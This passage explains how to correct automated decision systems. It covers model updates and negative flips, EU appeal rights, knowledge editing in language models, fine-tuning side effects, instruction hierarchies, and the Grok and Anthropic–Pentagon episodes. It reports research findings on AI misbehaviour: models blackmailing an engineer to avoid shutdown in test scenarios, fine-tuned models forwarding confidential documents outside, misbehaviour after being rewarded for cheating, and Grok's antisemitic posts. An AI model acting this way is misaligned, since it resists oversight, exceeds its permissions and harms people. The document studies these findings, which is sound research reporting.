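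Machine-learning researchers have developed several ways to limit negative flips. One is to train the new model to stay close to the old one wherever the old one was right. The training procedure then minimises a sum of two parts:

$$\text{error on the correct answers} + \lambda \times \text{distance from the old model where it was right}$$

Developers choose $\lambda$. A larger value produces fewer negative flips, but the new model may then correct fewer of the old errors. Researchers call this approach distillation, because the new model learns partly from the old model's outputs. Developers can also train several models from different random starting points and average their scores, which removes many of the accidental differences between one trained model and the next.

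A developer can also keep the old model unchanged and add a small one that acts only on the disputed kind of post. Suppose the added model changes the result for 120 of the 10,000 posts, correcting 110 errors and making 10 new ones. Accuracy still rises to 91 per cent, but only 10 people lose a correct result, rather than 200. Meta's health classifier seems to work in roughly this way. According to the published figures, it moves posts from automatic removal to human review. If that is all it does, it cannot cause the removal of any post that the old system would have left up. At worst, it could delay the removal of a forbidden post or give a reviewer the chance to leave it up by mistake.

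None of these methods eliminates negative flips, so somebody has to decide how many are acceptable. An operator could set a limit before each update, check it separately for small groups such as speakers of one language, and give people whose results change a quick way to appeal. It should also monitor the system after release. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025, so ordinary maintenance can evidently do considerable harm even when no user has demanded a change.

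### What European law requires after a complaint

The Brazilian user depended on a body that the company had created voluntarily. In the European Union, users now have legal rights under the Digital Services Act, whose text the Council of the EU (2022) published before it became law. When a platform removes a post, it must explain why and disclose whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. If a complaint has sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints by software alone. This comes close to the human appeal that the Board recommended and Meta declined to guarantee, although a supervisor need not examine every case.

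Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This costs them little or nothing, and if the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. The body should normally decide within 90 days, but it cannot impose a binding settlement, even about the single post in dispute.

Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and platforms have reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. The rate was 9.6 per cent at YouTube, 46.2 per cent at TikTok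 and 93.5 per cent at the online shop SHEIN.

Like the success rate of Idaho's budget reviews, these rates do not measure how often the system is wrong overall. A rate like SHEIN's suggests a system that removes products freely and checks properly only when a seller objects. Article 20 does not forbid this, because a platform can make the same mistake every day and still comply by correcting it for each person who complains.

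Out-of-court disputes are far rarer. Maynard counts 14,989 in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 decided complaints. Platforms lost 85.5 per cent of those that reached a decision, but Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests that many of these losses were defaults. The centre, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, and 88 per cent went against the platform. In 72 per cent of all its cases, the platform never sent the disputed material and the user won by default. When the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. For posts removed for nudity, the figure was 48 per cent, or 111 of 229.

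Winning a dispute often makes no practical difference. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which Appeals Centre Europe saw the material. The centre found for them in 68 per cent, but knew of only a handful of decisions that the platforms had carried out. One of the three, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84 per cent of its disputes, mostly over hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed. This suggests a general weakness in how the platforms handle a small language. Yet the centre rules only on the posts before it and leaves general observations about policy out of its decisions.

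Neither article obliges a platform to change its classifier. Article 20 requires it to reverse "its decision", and Article 21 requires it only to take part in good faith. Fees for lost disputes might make it cheaper to repair a classifier than to keep losing, but there are so few disputes that platforms have little financial reason to do so. The Act also allows platforms to stop processing complaints from people who often send manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in six months, nearly all at YouTube. These suspensions further reduce the number of people whose complaints could reveal a fault.

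Article 35 of the Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the systemic risks their services create. The measures it lists include adapting their algorithms and, as Appeals Centre Europe points out, carrying out the decisions of dispute bodies. In March 2026 the Commission and national regulators asked the centre for evidence of such risks, and it sent them the three organisations' cases. Users who win disputes can thus help regulators build a case for changing a classifier, but Articles 20 and 21 do not let users demand the change themselves.

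## Editing what a language model has learned

A company ordered to change its trained model can object, in the words of Sculley and colleagues, that "Changing Anything Changes Everything". This objection seems strongest for large language models, which write text by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. They have billions of parameters and no separate curve for asthma that a doctor could flatten. Researchers can nevertheless change a single fact in such a model by direct calculation, without training it again.

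Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications. The model wrongly treats one college as unaccredited and gives its graduates low scores. A rejected graduate proves that the college is accredited. The employer can reverse her rejection, but the model will make the same error with the next graduate unless the developer changes the system. Ideally, the change would affect all of the college's graduates and nobody else.

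### How a language model stores a fact

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves a fact. Their method, causal tracing, uses texts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle":

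1. They run the model normally and record its internal states.
2. They run it again with random noise added to the numbers for "Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one recorded state, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward networks contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model reads the end of the subject's name.

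They treat one matrix in such a network as a store of keys and values. The key $k$ is a list of numbers that represents the subject. Multiplying it by the matrix $W$ gives the value $v$, which later layers turn into an answer:

$$Wk = v$$

In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600 (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*), so $W$ has about 10 million entries. No part of $W$ is used only for the Space Needle, because any entry can affect the value for any subject.

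### How rank-one editing works

Meng and colleagues used this picture to build an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). To correct the fact about Alder College, a developer would take these steps:

1. **Find the layer.** Causal tracing suggests a feed-forward network in the middle of the model.
2. **Find the key.** The developer feeds in about 50 short random texts that end with "Alder College" and averages the resulting keys. This average is $k_*$.
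3. **Find the new value.** A search procedure looks for the value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "accredited". It also penalises changes in how the model completes "Alder College is a", so that Alder remains a college.
4. **Change the matrix.** The developer replaces $W$ with a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns $v_*$ for the key $k_*$.

The formula for the last step is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

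The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is the intended change, the gap between the value the developer wants and the one the matrix gives now. $C$ is the covariance of the keys, a table of which directions the keys of ordinary text point in and how strongly. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. $C^{-1}$ is its inverse, and the superscript $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row. $\Lambda$ is the intended change scaled so that $\hat{W}k_*$ equals exactly $v_*$. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

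Some simple algebra shows what happens to any other key $k$. Its value changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction is the share of the intended change that also applies to the output for $k$. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ has length 1, this share is the dot product of the two keys, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The output for a key whose dot product with $k_*$ is 0.6 shifts by 60 per cent of the intended change, and the output for a key at right angles to $k_*$ does not change.

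In a toy version, each key has two numbers and each value has one. The model treats a college as accredited if its value is above zero. The matrix is $W = (-0.5,\ 0.2)$, and the developer wants to raise Alder's value from −0.5 to 0.5, an intended change of 1.

| College | Really accredited? | Key | Value before | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | (1, 0) | −0.50 | 0.50 |
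| Birch | No | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.14 | 0.46 |
| Cedar | Yes | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The edit corrects Alder and leaves Cedar alone, but Birch gains 0.6 and now counts as accredited. Nobody had complained about Birch.

In a real model, $C$ is not the identity. Its inverse steers the edit away from directions that are common in ordinary text, so the spillover falls more on keys that are rare in Wikipedia. This limits the average damage, but the key for a small college or an unusual surname may well be rare.

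The edit is more likely to accidentally change other facts about Alder than facts about other colleges. The model reads from left to right, so its key for "Alder College" is the same whether the text goes on to mention accreditation, location or the founder. The edit changes the value used for all three, and only the penalty in the third step keeps the other two facts from changing.

Choosing which layer to edit also takes some trial and error. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported that the layer where tracing finds a fact can differ from the layer where editing works best. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, likewise found that the two ranges of layers overlapped but did not match, so they chose the layers by testing edits.

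### What a single edit changes

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues compiled 21,919 false statements, such as a wrong field of work for a scientist. They used false statements because a model is unlikely to have learned them already. After each edit, they checked whether the model gave the new answer, whether it also did so when the question was paraphrased, and whether it still gave the old answer for neighbouring subjects where that answer was right.

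They compared ROME with fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the unedited model preferred the right answer for 83 per cent of neighbouring subjects. Fine-tuning one layer on the new statement reduced this to 10 per cent. ROME reduced it only to 79 per cent, and the edited model still preferred the new answer for nearly all the paraphrases. In one example, they edited a model to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After edits with two rival methods, the model also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist, but ROME left his field unchanged.

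A change to one fact also implies changes to others. If Lionel Messi joins a team in Miami, he probably plays in a different league and lives in a different country. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) wrote several thousand edits, along with questions about such consequences. Average accuracy was between 38 and 66 per cent, even though they counted only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model could answer beforehand. For Alder, a model might say that the college is accredited and still reject its graduates for posts that require a recognised degree.

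Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *ChainEdit* that existing methods carried over only about 20 per cent of an edit's logical consequences. Their method uses rules to work out the implied facts and edits those as well. When they applied it with one common editing method to Llama 3, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters, the figure rose from 18.6 to 58.7 per cent. The rules do not always determine what else should change. If a record now lists Alice and Carol as sisters, the father listed for either woman may need correcting, and a person who knows the facts has to choose.

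In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, the methods updated 63 per cent of the linked facts that should have changed. They also turned 65 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same from right to wrong. This rate of negative flips is far worse than ROME's result on neighbouring subjects, probably because many of the study's questions concern the edited subject itself, such as a footballer's nationality after a change of team. Facts whose keys lay close to the edited key became wrong more often, as the spillover formula predicts, although the researchers did not test this by varying the distances.

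### Confining an edit to unused directions

Later methods try to prevent spillover by design. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, estimate the keys of existing knowledge from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and collect them in a matrix $K_0$. They then look for directions that these keys do not use, known as the null space. A projection matrix $P$ removes every other direction from an edit $\Delta$, so that

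$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In principle, facts in $K_0$ therefore keep their exact values, whatever the size of the edit. In practice the protection is approximate, because hardly any direction is completely unused, and Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its weight in the data falls below a small cut-off.

In the toy example, protecting Birch requires an edit at right angles to Birch's key. The new matrix is $(0.5,\ -0.55)$. Alder rises to 0.50 and Birch stays at −0.14, but Cedar drops from 0.20 to −0.55 because it was not on the protected list. If the developer also protects Cedar, no direction is left for the edit. A real layer has thousands of directions, so it has room for many edits, but not an unlimited number. The protected list is also only a sample of what the model has learned.

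Fang and colleagues made 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 and compared AlphaEdit with ROME and with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once.

| Model | Prefers the new answer | Neighbouring facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8% | 89% |
| ROME | 64% | 49% |
| MEMIT | 66% | 52% |
| AlphaEdit | 99% | 68% |

AlphaEdit did much better than the other methods, but scores on neighbouring facts still fell by 21 points. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the listed keys, and the questions about neighbouring facts evidently relied on other keys. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, AlphaEdit disturbed 71 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same, more than any of the other four methods.

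### What happens after thousands of edits

An operator that changes its model after every successful complaint will make many edits, and some will repair damage from earlier ones. Suppose the developer in the toy example makes the plain edit, notices that Birch has risen to 0.46, and edits it back to −0.14. The second edit lowers Alder from 0.50 to 0.14 and Cedar from 0.20 to −0.28. Cedar, which the first edit did not change, now counts as unaccredited.

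In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often each model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 99% | 49% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 97% | 48% | 48% |
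| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49% | 48% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48% | 98% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models did no better than a coin toss. Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether GPT-J's later recovery was real or came from the way they measured it.

Abilities unrelated to the edited facts also declined. By the end, the larger Llama model's score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1 on a broad test of academic knowledge and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on a reading test. The model's ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. A long series of factual corrections could therefore weaken a safeguard that nobody had disputed.

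The method also failed on two other models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, probably because their layers have a different internal layout. A developer can't assume that an editing method that works on one model will work on another.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) limits the damage by changing how fine-tuning works. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of the new answer even when it is already high. KLOD stops at 85 per cent and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other words. After 3,000 edits to Llama 3, the model kept 45 per cent of its original answers to questions that the edits should not have affected, against 16 per cent for AlphaEdit and 2 per cent for a leading fine-tuning method. On an easier set of questions, KLOD kept 86 per cent. Its average on general tests was 60.8, close to the unedited model's 62.1, while AlphaEdit's was 25.5. However, fewer of its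 edits carried over to paraphrases than under ordinary fine-tuning (47 per cent against 56).

By late 2026, researchers had greatly reduced the damage from successive edits but not eliminated it. An employer with a few disputes a year would stay far below these numbers, but a large platform that reverses millions of decisions would exceed them almost immediately if it edited its model after each reversal.

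### Fine-tuning that changes too little or too much

All these methods change facts about named subjects, and most of the tests use short answers. Park and Jo found that edits failed more often as answers grew longer in one family of language models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Complaints about decisions often concern a general tendency, such as marking down applicants with gaps in their employment. No single key stores such a tendency, so developers usually try to change it by fine-tuning.

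Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how fine-tuning can be too narrow. Their employer, Anthropic, had found that its Claude models and those of other companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional test scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with roughly three times as much of this data it fell to 1 per cent.

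Separate automated audits of other situations did not show the same improvement. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes a warning sign and leaves most of the problem in place. A better method was to train the model on conversations in which the assistant gave thoughtful guidance to a user facing an ethical dilemma. This achieved the same result on the original test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better on a broader audit.

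After a dispute, a developer could easily correct the screening model too narrowly. If it trains the model on overturned rejections of Alder graduates and then tests it on similar cases, the results will look excellent, but the model might still mark down graduates of every other small college for the same bad reason.

The effects of fine-tuning can also spread much further than the developer intended. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which training on a narrow task leads a model to misbehave on a wide range of unrelated questions, though more on some than on others. Even training meant to improve behaviour can have side effects. For *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow written rules of conduct. When they disguised harmful requests as mathematics problems, the original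 model answered 8.1 per cent of them harmfully and the trained versions at most 1.4 per cent. On another test, the share of subtly misaligned answers rose from 1.0 per cent to between 15.0 and 40.5 per cent, depending on how the rules were written. The researchers found no extreme cases, and some of the flagged answers were merely politically sensitive. But in a separate scenario, two of the trained versions forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, which the original had declined to do.

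How far a change spreads depends on a model's earlier training as well as the training examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different values, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values. Two employers could therefore fix the same complaint with the same examples and get different results. Training on suitable documents first may make fine-tuning more predictable, and Kutasov and colleagues cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent with documents and stories about well-behaved AI. But according to *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), such documents did not protect models from the broad misbehaviour that can follow when training rewards them for cheating.

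### Keeping the correction outside the model

A developer can also leave the parameters alone and put the correction elsewhere, such as in the model's input. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, adding the new fact to the input beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and 29 on another. When this approach failed on these models, they usually gave no answer, which in a screening system could at least prompt someone to look at the application.

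The employer could correct the Alder error in several places outside the model:

| Where the correction sits | How it would work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Every application arrives with a note that Alder is accredited | The notes pile up, and the model makes poor use of those in the middle |
| A store of corrections | Software adds the note only to applications that mention Alder | An applicant writes the college's initials, and the software finds no match |
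| A retrieved document | Software looks up each college in the official register | The search returns the wrong college or an outdated register |
| An output filter | Software sends any rejection that mentions accreditation to a person | The model gives a low score without stating the reason |

The employer can list in advance the applications that each correction will affect, and can remove a correction by deleting its entry. Bystanders like Birch are unaffected unless a correction is matched to the wrong application. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends trying external sources first and making only small edits to parameters. It favors retrieved documents because operators can update and check them, but warns that a search may return irrelevant passages and that the system needs a way to settle conflicts between sources.

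Looking up the official register also corrects errors about every college and gives the model a source that applicants can see and dispute. The employer changes the operating logic without changing any of the model's parameters. The standing instructions that operators attach to every chatbot conversation offer similar flexibility, but they can affect every user at once.

But each of these methods requires someone to state the correction clearly enough for software to apply it. "Alder is accredited" is easy to state, but "Don't undervalue people who cared for relatives" is much harder, because applicants describe such work in many ways and some don't mention it. An output filter would catch only the cases where the reason appears in the output.

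### How to tell whether a change is local

The engineers' objection is largely right for edits to a model's parameters, since even the best methods changed some answers that they should have left alone. But the damage varies so much that the objection is a poor reason to refuse every request. A single rank-one edit lowered GPT-J's score on neighbouring subjects by about four points, while thousands of edits ruined some models. The measured damage also depends on which facts the developer tests, and results were much worse for other facts about the same subject.

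A developer can measure most of this before releasing a change. For the Alder edit, a reasonable set of tests would cover:

- other ways of asking about Alder's accreditation, including questions that need long answers;
- facts that should follow from it, such as whether Alder graduates qualify for a particular post;
- facts about Alder that should stay the same;
- the colleges whose keys are closest to Alder's, which the spillover formula can identify before the edit;
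- general ability and refusals of unsafe requests;
- situations unlike the complaint, to find out whether fine-tuning has spread too far or not far enough;
- negative flips among past applications.

Some of these checks can stop a bad change early. Huang and colleagues' method plans an edit together with its neighbouring facts, then tests whether the planned values would produce the right answers. If too many fail, the software does not make the edit. Jeong and colleagues compare the probabilities that the old and new models give to every possible next word, which can reveal drift before any answer changes. On questions that should not have changed, this measure of drift was 13.9 for ROME, 4.8 for AlphaEdit and 1.1 for KLOD. Zhang and Weckauff's team found signs that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can predict which questions it will get wrong afterwards. If this holds up,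 developers will know better which answers to check.

Zhang and Li's survey proposes a release procedure with thresholds that a change must meet, a gradual rollout, continued monitoring, a way to reverse the change and a record of what the developer did. A developer who has kept the old model can easily restore it, but doing so also loses every later correction. Removing only one edit is harder. If the developer in the toy example subtracts the Alder edit after making the Birch repair, Alder's value falls to −0.86, below its original −0.50, and Cedar remains wrong. An auditor may be able to find such edits without the developer's records. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that a ROME edit leaves a rank-one pattern in the matrix, which can help identify the edited layer and the kind of fact involved.

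The objection is strongest when a complaint concerns a tendency that nobody can write down as a rule. A lookup cannot correct it, a rank-one edit has no key to target, and the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. The operator can still try fine-tuning and discard the result if it does badly in tests. It can also have people make those decisions instead of the model, which requires no change to the parameters.

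## Who may change a chatbot's instructions: Grok and the Pentagon

An employer that screens applications with a language model can try to correct a general tendency in the model by adding a sentence to the standing instructions that go with every application. The sentence could tell the model not to mark people down for time they spent caring for relatives. This would not change the model's parameters, and the employer could delete the sentence the next day. A rejected applicant can ask for such a change, but only the employer or its supplier can make it.

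Companies also rewrite instructions for their own reasons. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, repeatedly changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok after Musk complained about its answers. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought in court after disagreeing about limits on how the government could use Claude.

### The layers that govern a chatbot

Training sets a chatbot's parameters and so its general habits. The developer also sets fixed limits on what the model will do for anyone and enforces them largely through further training. The operator then writes standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which software places before the user's request in every conversation. Both reach the model as text, so the developer has to train it to give some text priority.

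The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the company's order of priority in five levels of authority. Its "developer", a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models, corresponds to the operator here.

| Level | Who writes the instructions | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its policies | Nobody in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages to the model | Only OpenAI |
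| Developer | The operator | OpenAI, through the two levels above |
| User | The user, while OpenAI adds defaults such as objectivity | The operator, or the user by asking explicitly |
| Guideline | OpenAI, for matters such as tone | The operator or the user, even by implication |

An operator can therefore tell the model to argue for one political side, as long as the instruction is explicit, but the operator cannot switch off a root rule, such as the ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

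A job applicant has no level of authority of her own. The employer writes the standing instructions and usually the request too, and her CV reaches the model as quoted material, which by default has no authority. The rule is sensible, because otherwise she could hide a line in her CV telling the model to approve her, but it also means that the person with the most at stake cannot instruct the model. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the latest Spec in which a user asks for help comparing job offers. The model may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows these assumptions and lets the user correct them. An applicant whom an employer screens with the same model has no chance to correct its assumptions.

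OpenAI gives operators broad latitude because it expects those that restrict users too much to lose business. That may work for a shop's chatbot, but a job applicant cannot ask the employer to use a different model, and a benefits claimant has only one agency to apply to. Some of OpenAI's commitments also cover only its own products. It promises to tell ChatGPT users the important rules behind the model's behaviour, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages. OpenAI encourages business customers to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

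### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026 that reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command essentially unchanged.

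The duty to control and communicate side effects, such as deleting files during another task, did drop from root level to user level, so operators and users can now explicitly waive it. This may make little practical difference, because users could already authorise many such effects. OpenAI also added a section instructing the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag signs that someone has compromised that oversight.

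"Care" includes considering the circumstances of the people a model's work affects. This might help the applicant, but she cannot invoke it against the employer's instructions. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

### An unauthorised change in May 2025

One company, xAI, controlled every layer of Grok except the user's request. It trained the model, wrote its instructions and owned X, the social network where Grok publicly answers users who tag it.

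In February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). An xAI engineer said that an employee had added the instructions believing they would help, that Musk was not involved, and that the company had removed them once users pointed them out.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the instructions again. Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including ones about a baseball player's pay and a picture of a dog. A South African court and experts have rejected the claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide.

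By the evening of 15 May xAI had reversed the change. It said somebody had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's instructions and stop employees changing them without review. It also promised to monitor answers around the clock, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

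xAI's statement establishes that a person put a political instruction into the system, but leaves open who and why. The Decoder suspected political direction, because Musk had often promoted the same claim. That is a reason to ask questions, but it does not show that he ordered the change.

On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and the cause of this second fault is even less certain. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" about South Africa also affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust. The evidence for that instruction is Grok's own account of its prompt, and chatbots can invent such accounts. By 21 May Grok was again using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

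### Sixteen hours in July

Musk had objected to Grok's answers before the July episode. In June, after Grok said that right-wing violence in America tends to be more deadly, a user complained that it was too progressive. Several studies support Grok's answer, but Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In a similar case reported by WBUR (2025), Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would fix that by morning, and the answer changed to low fertility rates, in line with his own views.

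Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's published instructions to have it assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and make "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, wrote that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the change. Musk's complaints make it likely, but these accounts contain no published order from him.

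A separate change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in full on the web page *Groks instructies*, an update to other software that feeds the chatbot added old, discarded instructions to its prompt. The next day Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with them and called itself "MechaHitler". A troll account provoked one of the exchanges. xAI disabled Grok on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

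xAI looked for the cause through ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad behaviour stopped. It blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI said that in a thread full of hatred, these lines led Grok to match what others had written when it should have refused. The company deleted the old instructions and tested the system on simulations of the threads that had triggered the behaviour. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the company restored the account on Saturday 12 July.

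Two days before this explanation, Czopek had pointed to the published line about politically incorrect claims. Both that line and the old instructions were apparently active on 8 July. xAI's account fits the timing, but the company released only the conclusion of its experiments, and it had a motive to blame an accident instead of a policy its owner had wanted. Outsiders cannot rule out that the two sets of instructions had a combined effect.

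### What else moved when the instructions changed

New York Times reporters tested how successive versions of xAI's instructions affected Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that they asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's interface for businesses, each time with the instructions xAI had used on a particular date, so they could compare versions without waiting for xAI to change the public chatbot.

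Under the instructions of 11 July, Grok's answers were further to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. According to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A business version of Grok without xAI's political instructions gave more neutral answers, much like those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The instructions therefore had a strong effect, but part of it was the opposite of what Musk seems to have wanted.

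Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes Musk's post of 12 July, in which he said he had spent several hours on the system prompt but could not get Grok to avoid both extremes. He blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" and hoped the next model would do better. Three days later xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

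The July posts also affected Grok 4, the next version. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's explanation of two faults in the model. When users asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the jokes about "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the instructions to stop both.

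Sculley and colleagues' warning that "changing anything changes everything" therefore applies even when nobody changes a parameter. An instruction precedes every conversation, and no formula predicts which answers it will affect, whereas a developer who edits a fact can at least calculate which neighbouring keys are most exposed. One great advantage of instructions is that deleting a line removes its direct effect completely, while repairing a damaged matrix can cause new damage, as the colleges in the toy example showed.

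The employer could measure the effect of its sentence about carers before adopting it. Language models can give different answers to the same text, so it should first run 1,000 past applications twice under the old instructions. Suppose 30 results differ between those two runs, and 90 differ from the first run when the new sentence is added. The sentence probably caused about 60 of those 90 changes. If 25 of the 60 are carers who now pass and 35 are people whose applications never mentioned care, the sentence affects many applicants the complaint wasn't about. The employer could then reword it and test it again the same afternoon.

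The changes to Grok weaken the engineering objection as a reason for turning people down. Grok's instructions changed at least four times between 6 and 15 July, for all users at once. xAI says one of these changes was an accident, but The Decoder reports that the company sometimes adjusted Grok in direct response to Musk's complaints. A company that makes such changes for its own purposes can hardly call an applicant's request too disruptive to test. But the July changes do support requiring tests before release, whoever asks for the change.

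### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Grok's owner could change whatever he disliked, but the Pentagon, as an operator, depended on a developer, Anthropic. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger the systems they supply.

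*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company made this request on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

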